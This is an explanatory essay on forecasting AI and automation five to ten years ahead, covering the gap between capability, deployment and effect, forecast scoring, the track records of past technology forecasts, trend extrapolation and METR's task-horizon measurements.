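# Forecasting AI and automation five to ten years ahead: methods, limits and the practice of watching competitors

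## What is being forecast, and why are five to ten years hard?

Technology forecasting means estimating what machines will be able to do in the future, how widely people will use them, and what will change as a result. Firms use forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) and automation to plan buildings and staff, and governments use them to plan training, energy supply and regulation. Much of this planning looks five to ten years ahead, and the decisions usually must be made long before anyone can see how the technology turned out.

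Amazon, the second-largest corporate employer in the United States, faces a decision of this kind. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, describes a New York Times investigation into internal plans to eventually automate about 75% of the company's operations, which might let it avoid some 600,000 future hires. According to Engadget's *New report leaks Amazon's proposed mass-automation plans*, executives expected to sell twice as many products by 2033 and would otherwise need those 600,000 people to meet the demand. An Amazon spokesperson told the Times that the plans reflected one team's view.

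Suppose a smaller retailer reads this news while choosing between two warehouse designs, one for a thousand human pickers and one for robots. The building will still be in use in 2033. If the retailer builds for robots that never become reliable, it has paid for floor space that people cannot use well. If it builds for people and the robots do arrive, it must refit a working building while its rivals ship more cheaply. A company deciding whether to train a department for work that AI may do by 2033 has the same problem with its employees' careers.

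### Capability, deployment and effect

The retailer's question about 2033 contains three questions, about *capability* (what a system can do), *deployment* (where it is in use) and *effect* (what that use changes in output or jobs). People who answer different ones often think they disagree.

Vulcan, Amazon's first robot with a sense of touch, shows how far apart capability, deployment and effects on jobs can be. It can do much of the work of picking items from shelves and stowing them, but when Del Rey wrote about it in November 2025, Amazon was running it in only a couple of facilities. There it handled the top and bottom shelves of four-shelf units, and people did the rest. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, told Del Rey that a warehouse with a thousand employees today could have a thousand or more as robots spread, because more orders would bring more exceptions for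 people to sort out and more machines for them to repair.

Brady's claim and the leaked plan can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. A company whose sales double could keep the thousand people it now employs in a warehouse and still avoid hiring several hundred more. An effect is the difference from what would have happened otherwise, so a forecast of an effect is hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies that alternative. Past data are also hard to interpret. Del Rey cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found fewer employees per Amazon facility than at any point in 16 years, but adds that some of the fall comes from the company's growing number of small delivery sites.

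Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for AI as a whole in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of other people's forecasts for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and the team checked it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They write that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045 may both be correct, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will first appear, perhaps inside a single laboratory, and the economist is predicting when the labour market will measurably change.

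The gap between the two dates can be longer than fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also give reasons to doubt that AI will take as long. Software reaches users over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Very capable AI systems might also help firms install them. The lag is therefore uncertain too, and a forecaster cannot simply add a fixed number of years, taken from past technologies, to the date of a capability.

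Economists appear to expect substantial AI progress but only modest economic effects. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put questions about the American economy to 69 economists, along with AI experts, members of the public and people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the economists on average put a 61% probability on "moderate" or "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Even moderate progress meant semi-autonomous research laboratories and coding systems that finish work that would take a person five days. Yet the median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, not far above the 2% or so in most official and private forecasts. In their written reasons, some economists pointed to the slow spread of earlier technologies, and others to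 the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

In the same study, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about economic outcomes mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. A better forecast of capability would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved. The retailer with the warehouse most needs a forecast of deployment, meaning when robots will work reliably in buildings like its own and at what price. A government planning retraining needs a forecast of effect.

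### Reading and scoring a probabilistic forecast

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. Suppose an engineer forecasts the year in which robots will first pick nine items out of ten for less than a human picker costs, and gives 2033 as her *median*. She thinks this is as likely to happen after 2033, or never, as before it. Her *interval* shows how unsure she is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for 80% credible intervals, ranges in which the forecaster believes the true result will fall with 80% probability. If the engineer's 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2045 and she splits the remaining 20% evenly between earlier and later, she sees a 10% chance that it happens before 2029. For a warehouse that opens in 2028, that 10% chance may matter more than the median.

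A panel's median forecast is the answer of the person in the middle. When the median economist expects growth of 2.5%, half of the panel expects at least that much, but the figure does not show how unsure any of them is.

A *conditional forecast* answers a question on the supposition that something else happens. The economists in the survey gave rapid progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%. Supposing that it did happen, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year; without the supposition, 2.5%. Some rough arithmetic shows how the two figures relate. If they were averages, growth outside the rapid scenario, *x*, would have to satisfy

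0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × *x* = 2.5

which gives *x* of about 2.3%. A reader who thinks rapid progress much likelier, say 40%, can put in that number and get 0.40 × 3.5 + 0.60 × 2.3, or about 2.8%. (Medians do not combine exactly as averages do, so this is only an approximation.) The reader has kept the economists' view of the economy and replaced their view of AI, which the single figure of 2.5% would not allow. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to put conditions on the decision-maker's own choices too, since a bare 20% chance of some event is no guide to whether a given policy would change it.

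*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% happen about four times in five. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can achieve it by being vague. The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also measures how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average, over a set of yes-or-no questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

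Suppose we ask ten questions like "Will this robot be working at more than 15 sites by the end of next year?", and five of the ten events happen.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Tomas | 80% on five, 20% on five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.16 |
| Ines | 100% on Tomas's first five, 0% on the others | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.20 |

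Tomas's eight good forecasts each drew a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 and his two bad ones 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 1.6, or 0.16 per question. Ruth is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are of no use to a planner. Ines sorted the questions exactly as Tomas did and still scored better than Ruth, even though she claimed a certainty she did not have and took a full-point penalty for each of her two misses.

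A single forecast is not enough to judge a forecaster. If Tomas gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, he may have been careless or unlucky, and we can only tell which by scoring his forecasts on many questions with known answers. Few such questions exist for forecasts five to ten years ahead.

### Why this range is awkward

From 2026, five to ten years ahead means 2031 to 2036. According to the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*, some writers reserve "long-range" for forecasts of ten years or more, though there is no agreed definition. The retailer is interested in the range just below that.

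Forecasts of one or two years rest mostly on things that already exist. In 2026 Amazon was testing a new generation of its Proteus transport robot in its laboratories and expected to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. It had also piloted STARK, a machine that lifts full containers from conveyors, in Barcelona, and planned to bring it to 15 European sites by 2027. A forecast of Amazon's robots for 2027 can start from these plans, though such plans can fail. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robotic arms, on Amazon's news site in October 2025. By 25 February 2026 the company had added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations. A forecaster who had counted on Blue Jay learned of the mistake within four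 months and could correct the rest of the forecast.

Over several decades, the possibilities spread so widely that forecasters can offer only broad scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists asked to assume rapid AI progress gave an 80% interval of 1% to 7% for annual growth in 2050. Over the 24 years from 2026, growth of 1% a year would make the economy about a quarter larger, and 7% would make it five times as large. Warehouse owners don't design buildings around that range, and don't need to, because they will have rebuilt or sold them by then.

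Firms are spending money now based on what they expect in five to ten years. Amazon expects the investment of more than $10 billion that FreightWaves describes to bring both new robots and 25,000 more workers in Europe by the end of the decade. But most of what makes short forecasts work is missing at that range, because the products of 2034 are not yet in anyone's laboratory. Forecasters can still use trends, but a small error in a growth rate that is harmless over one year compounds over eight.

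Sarma and colleagues point out that extending a trend assumes continuity, so the method cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. They say that technical limits, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public hostility or regulation could stall AI. A planner can reasonably treat each of these as unlikely over eighteen months, but it would be odd if no such obstacle or new method made a difference over eight years.

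The benchmark used in a forecast may also stop being useful before the forecast period ends. MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and later models scored so close together in the high 80s that the test could hardly be used to compare them. A ten-year forecast of MMLU scores made in 2020 would have lost most of its meaning after three years.

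Long-range forecasters also have few finished forecasts to learn from. In a decade, someone who forecasts eight years ahead gets one round of results, compared with nine or ten for someone who forecasts one year ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because forecasters had often worded them too loosely to judge. For AGI, there is no such record because it has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a model will pass a given test next year but poorly calibrated on when machines will match people in general ability.

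A forecast at this range can also change its own outcome, because people have time to act on it. Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips became a schedule that the industry worked to, and Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasts of AI progress also attract money and talent, and they can provoke regulation that slows that progress. This makes it hard to judge later how much of the result the forecaster foresaw and how much the forecast influenced.

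Forecasters extend measured trends, model the computing power and research that drive AI, or use forecasts from experts, forecasting panels and prediction markets. They score occupations task by task to forecast effects on jobs, and fit curves to firms' adoption of a technology to forecast its spread. Many firms use none of these methods and instead watch what their competitors adopt.

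## How accurate have past technology forecasts been at this range?

The record of technology forecasts five to ten years ahead is thin, and much of it is unusable. In a 2019 review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser gave seven reasons why we can learn so little from old forecasts.

Loose wording is the most obvious obstacle to checking old forecasts. In 1980 a forecaster put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, roughly 4% above the true figure of about 6.1 billion. It is harder to score a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks how many services count as many, and whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else would qualify. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in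 2000, but one of the two available sources counted only people aged 15 and over, and the sources disagreed.

Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no simple baseline forecast of the same events to compare theirs with, such as an extended trend or a poll taken at the time. Without a baseline, a forecaster can look skilled by predicting easy things, such as Muehlhauser's example that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years.

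His other reasons are that forecasters had little incentive to try hard, because hardly anyone planned to check their answers, that researchers rarely ran experiments that could show why one method beat another, and that old forecasts may differ too much from the ones a reader needs today. Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of old long-range forecasts to get round some of these problems, but Muehlhauser advises against drawing large conclusions from it too.

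### The hundred innovations of 1967

The best-known list of technology forecasts that has been graded comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It named one hundred innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from industry and universities grade each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

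Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2017) also notes that they would have taken even bets, give or take a factor of five, on a separate list of "less likely" innovations. That implies probabilities between about 17% and 83% for that list, so they must have put the hundred innovations on their main list above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but adds that we cannot tell how hard the list was because nobody polled other experts in 1967.

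Accuracy varied by field. According to Albright's abstract, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or fewer in each of the other eight fields. The judges gave high marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and very low ones to human hibernation. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, similarly argues that someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past trends would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics. Kay also notes that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible by 1998, "but we don't want them".

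AI is a kind of computing, but I would not apply the 80% for computing to the retailer's robots, which must also grip, lift and move, and which someone must want to buy at the price. One list is also too little evidence to set a rate for any field. Still, a planner who hears that a technology is "very likely" within a decade or more has better reason to write down 50% than 90%.

Who grades the forecasts also matters. The futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored their own forecasts at about 67%, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. An outside panel might have given both lower scores.

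### Accuracy one year ahead and twenty-five years ahead

The cleanest evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored thousands of forecasts of world politics. His Good Judgment Project ran a forecasting tournament for IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart of accuracy against the time left before each question closed, taken from one of the project's unpublished reports.

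The chart measures accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Of the three imaginary forecasters in the last section, Ruth would score 0.5, and Tomas and Ines, who sorted the questions identically, would both score 0.8.

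About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters, the small group with the best records, did substantially better than chance, and they were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with a slow decline in accuracy at longer range. Applying it to an eight-year forecast is a large extrapolation, because most of the project's questions ran for one to six months and eight years is nearly eight times the longest range on the chart. How fast accuracy falls with range also depends on the type of question. If a question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, a month before that date the forecaster already knows most of the answer.

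Tetlock had also asked experts to forecast further ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of a set of countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with the other participants and with two simple rules, using the Brier score, where lower is better.

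| Question | Years ahead | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule assigns every country the actual frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in nuclear weapons beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, and everyone's error roughly doubled between 10 and 25 years. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while on borders both groups' AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.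 They accept the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that nuclear programmes depend on a few conditions, whereas borders change for many local reasons.

So some things are predictable 25 years ahead, but the result is fragile. Every "yes" in the nuclear questions came from India, Pakistan or North Korea, and 65% of all the probabilities participants gave were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they attribute whatever long-range skill emerged to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Some questions in an automation forecast are similar, such as how many warehouses will be due for rebuilding by 2034, but questions about the abilities of an AI system that nobody has designed yet are not.

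Most participants in the study whose estimates started at 10% or more raised them too little as the period lengthened. Planners can correct this error with a simple formula. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, so a 20% chance in five years becomes 36% in ten and 67% in twenty-five. Someone who gives low-cost robot picking a 20% chance by 2031 and 25% by 2036 should have a reason for thinking that progress will slow.

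### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He then added, "It might be ten years", a period that has now passed.

He was partly right about capability. By 2017 a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, Deena Mousa reports in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). But most later models look for a single finding in a single type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. People disagree about how much the systems have improved since. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*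 quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could replace a great many radiologists now, but argues that it is not ready to do so.

Radiology AI is widely deployed, but few hospitals let a model read scans alone. American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models by the time Mousa wrote, and one investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2024. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers, pay only if a licensed physician does the final read, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed.

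Hinton's advice depended on the effect on jobs, and there he was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites the economist Christoph Herpfer's figure of about 10% more active radiologists in the United States than ten years ago. Imaging Technology News (2024) gives a larger rise, 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, for those enrolled to treat Medicare patients. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Demand for scans grew, and radiologists do other work as well: a study of three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. (A reader of Mousa's article objected that the total included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, so the share for a typical scan-reading radiologist is probably higher.)

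The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, argues that Hinton was speaking within his expertise when he predicted that AI would do the diagnosing, but not when he gave advice about training. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. Even so, a radiology residency takes five or six years, so hospitals that followed his advice and stopped training in 2016 would have been short of new radiologists from about 2021, while the number of scans was rising.

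### Driverless cars

In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars within five years. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021. On 22 April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors, "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year."

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had said and only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their self-driving system, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat. By the end of 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in parts of Phoenix,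 San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Baidu ran services in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

Ford and Musk got their deployment forecasts wrong because they overestimated capability, and their cars could not yet drive without supervision. Waymo's could by 2020, inside an area the company had mapped in detail. Waymo then needed five more years to expand to five metropolitan areas, so a taxi firm in Phoenix would have needed quite a different forecast from one in Chicago.

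### Go

Forecasters of computer Go made the opposite mistake. In July 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired that he thought it might take ten years, though he said he did not like to make predictions.

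It took two years. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. It combined a search method that Coulom had helped to invent with neural networks trained on human games and then on millions of games that the program played against itself. These forecasts were only about capability, which had a clear test and did not depend on deployment.

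### Does capability come early and deployment late?

The lesson often drawn from such cases is that capability arrives earlier than forecast and deployment later, but these cases support only the second half. Deployment was late for driverless cars and, if we take replacing radiologists as the test, for radiology. Capability came early only in Go, which is not enough to show a pattern. It came late in driving, and in radiology it came roughly on time for single findings but not for the whole range of scans.

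I think the kind of test explains the difference better. Go has fixed rules, a program can practise it without limit, and a lost game hurts nobody. A car or a scanner meets conditions that its developers did not foresee, and its mistakes can kill. Forecasts may therefore tend to predict success in closed tests too late and reliable work in open conditions too early. A retailer that uses a robot's laboratory score to predict when it will be ready for use could then expect it too soon. This is only a guess, because it rests on three cases chosen after the results were known.

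Some technologies have also been clear exceptions to slow deployment. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed American forecasts since 1950 and found that factories adopted the integration technologies of the 1980s more slowly than forecasters had expected, but adopted the internet in the 1990s far faster. In radiology, American regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. Radiologists adopted it quickly because Medicare began to pay for its use in 2001, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. Yet according to Works in Progress, a study of 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 found that the seven that adopted such software did 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancers.

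Famous failures are a biased sample, because we remember Hut and Hinton for being so wrong and forget people who gave sensible dates. Famous successes are biased in the same way, and Muehlhauser complains that people on both sides of the argument mostly swap anecdotes. Grading a whole list of forecasts written down before the results were known, as Albright and Tetlock did, avoids this bias. About 55 of the 1967 forecasts failed, including dozens that nobody now remembers, so overconfidence at long range is not just an effect of which forecasts people remember. However, Albright's judges graded only whether an innovation had arrived, without separating what was possible from what was in use. Testing the pattern properly would take many scored forecasts of both, and the nearest thing for AI is the record of expert surveys and forecasting tournaments.

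## How far ahead can measured trends be extended?

*Trend extrapolation*, the extension of a measured series into the future, is one of the few forecasting methods whose usual error we can measure. Few old predictions are precise enough to grade, but a researcher can apply a rule for extending a trend to the early part of a data series and compare its forecasts with the later part. Forecasters call this *hindcasting*. It can turn thirty years of prices for one technology into hundreds of test forecasts.

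### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used past data to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to milk, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They started from a general version of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year. That percentage differs greatly between technologies. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, while the price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without any trend.

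Farmer and Lafond work with the natural logarithm of cost, because equal percentage changes in cost are equal steps in its logarithm. If *y* is the log of the cost, their basic model is

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*

Here *μ* is the *drift*, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shock *n* is a random number that varies from year to year and averages zero. Its standard deviation, *K*, is the size of a typical shock. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. The forecast of the log cost *τ* years ahead is today's value plus *τ* times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last *m* yearly changes.

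The more familiar way to extend a trend is to draw the best-fitting line through all the points, which assumes that the cost returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so a price that jumps this year starts next year from the higher level. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range.

The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. Each future year brings a shock that nobody can foresee, with variance *K*². The variances of independent shocks add up, so *τ* years contribute *K*²*τ*. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only *m* noisy changes, and an average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*. A mistake in the drift repeats every year. After *τ* years it is *τ* times as large, and its variance is *τ*² times as large. Together,

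error variance = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when *τ* = *m*, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, its main source of error is a mistaken estimate of the rate of progress.

Suppose the retailer from the first section has seven yearly prices for a robot arm, and so six yearly changes (*m* = 6). The arm costs $100,000 today. Let the drift be −0.10 and *K* be 0.15, the values that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules.

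| Years ahead | *τ* + *τ*²/6 | Typical error in log cost | Forecast price | Forecast give or take one typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.16 | $90,000 | $77,000 to $106,000 |
| 5 | 9.17 | 0.45 | $61,000 | $39,000 to $96,000 |
| 10 | 26.67 | 0.77 | $37,000 | $17,000 to $80,000 |

The typical error at ten years is nearly five times the error at one year. The true price should fall inside the range in the last column about two-thirds of the time, or somewhat less often because six changes are also too few to measure *K* well. With 33 past changes, the number Farmer and Lafond had for solar, the typical error at ten years would fall to 0.54.

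### What the hindcasts found

For each technology, Farmer and Lafond used six consecutive years of costs (*m* = 5) to forecast every later year in the record, up to twenty years ahead. They then moved the six-year window forward by one year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts.

The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. The shocks were correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each shock carry over into the following year, the predicted errors matched the real ones at almost every horizon from one to twenty years. Correlation of this strength makes little difference to a one-year forecast. At ten years, it raises the retailer's typical error from 0.77 to about 1.0 and widens the range to between $13,000 and $102,000, so the top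 of the range is above today's price.

A planner can turn such a range into a probability. If the robot now costs one and a half times as much per item picked as a person does, and the cost of a person stays flat, then with the same drift and correlated shocks the chance that the robot is cheaper is about 3% after one year, 56% after five and 72% after ten. Farmer and Lafond compared solar modules in the same way with a hypothetical technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and did not improve. They found that the chance of solar being cheaper would pass 50% after about eleven years.

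The test has weaknesses. The authors chose the figure of 63% because it matched the forecast errors. Averaging the correlations in the individual series gave only 25%, which their tests rejected. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They made this cut using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The results therefore describe technologies that turned out to improve, and a planner today cannot be sure that a chosen technology will. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals, plastics and metals, and none is a robot or an AI system. Beyond eleven years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

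Cost per watt is also a favourable case for the method, because a dollar per watt means much the same from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond point out that the price of a television does not, because televisions got better as well as cheaper. A price series for robot arms would have the same flaw, since it would not show changes in what the arms can pick up.

The main alternative is Wright's law, which ties the fall in cost to cumulative production rather than time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared the two laws with several others and found that these two roughly tied for first place. They give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially while costs fall exponentially. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) reports that they are still the two best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average global costs. Using Wright's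 law requires assuming a path for future production, which for a robot means forecasting its sales. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) has since applied a similar approach to the spread of technologies.

Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested simple statistical forecasts on 136 economic series, such as inflation, growth and interest rates, each covering roughly 150 years. They forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, with intervals that should contain the result 68% of the time. For series that tend to return to a normal level, such as growth in GDP per person, the simplest model that did well had intervals that, in the middle half of cases, contained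 the result between 61% and 80% of the time at 10 years and between 53% and 78% at 25. For interest rates, which drift without returning to a normal level, a random walk was reasonably well calibrated at both 10 and 25 years. No model was well calibrated at 50 years, and none was the best for both kinds of series.

A simple method can give fairly reliable forecast intervals ten or even 25 years ahead. But Lunsford and West gave their models at least 48 years of data, while the best-known trend in AI began only in 2019. A ten-year average is also easier to forecast than the value in the tenth year.

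### How METR measures the task horizon

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's *task horizon*, which is how long a task can be, in the time it takes a skilled person, before the system fails at it too often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases the measure on about 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster, takes about eight hours.

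Kwa and colleagues paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. (They used the geometric mean, which a few very slow attempts affect less.) Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. For each system they fitted a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

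Here *t* is the length of the task, and *β* sets how steeply success falls. If *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the system's 50% task horizon. METR also reports an 80% task horizon, the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person, so a task horizon is not the time they can work unsupervised, though people easily misread it that way. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour task horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always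 failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The task horizon has grown from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. For some later models, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Released | 50% task horizon | 80% task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
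| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between the two Claude models from Anthropic, the 50% figure more than doubled, while the 80% figure rose by less than half. Over the longer series, both figures had grown at almost the same rate, and the intervals are too wide to show that this has changed. The 80% column is still the better guide for a firm that needs reliable work, and its figures remain far short of a person's working day.

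### Four months or seven

Kwa and colleagues found that the task horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months) from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Recent progress looks faster. Using only models from 2024, they estimated a doubling time of 143 days. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and estimated 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%.

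Whether the task horizon doubles every four months or every seven makes a large difference over five years. At seven months per doubling, it doubles about 8.6 times and grows about 380-fold. At four months, it doubles 15 times and grows about 33,000-fold. Starting from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, the slower rate leads to tasks that would take one person a little over two working years, and the faster rate to tasks that would take almost two hundred.

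The choice between the two rates matters much less for predicting when AI systems will reach a level not far above today's. Kwa and colleagues considered tasks that take one working month, or 167 hours. Getting there from 12 hours in February 2026 takes just under four doublings, which would end in spring 2028 if each takes seven months and in spring 2027 if each takes four. The trend is therefore safer for a planner who wants to know when AI will reach such a threshold than for one who wants to know how capable it will be in 2031.

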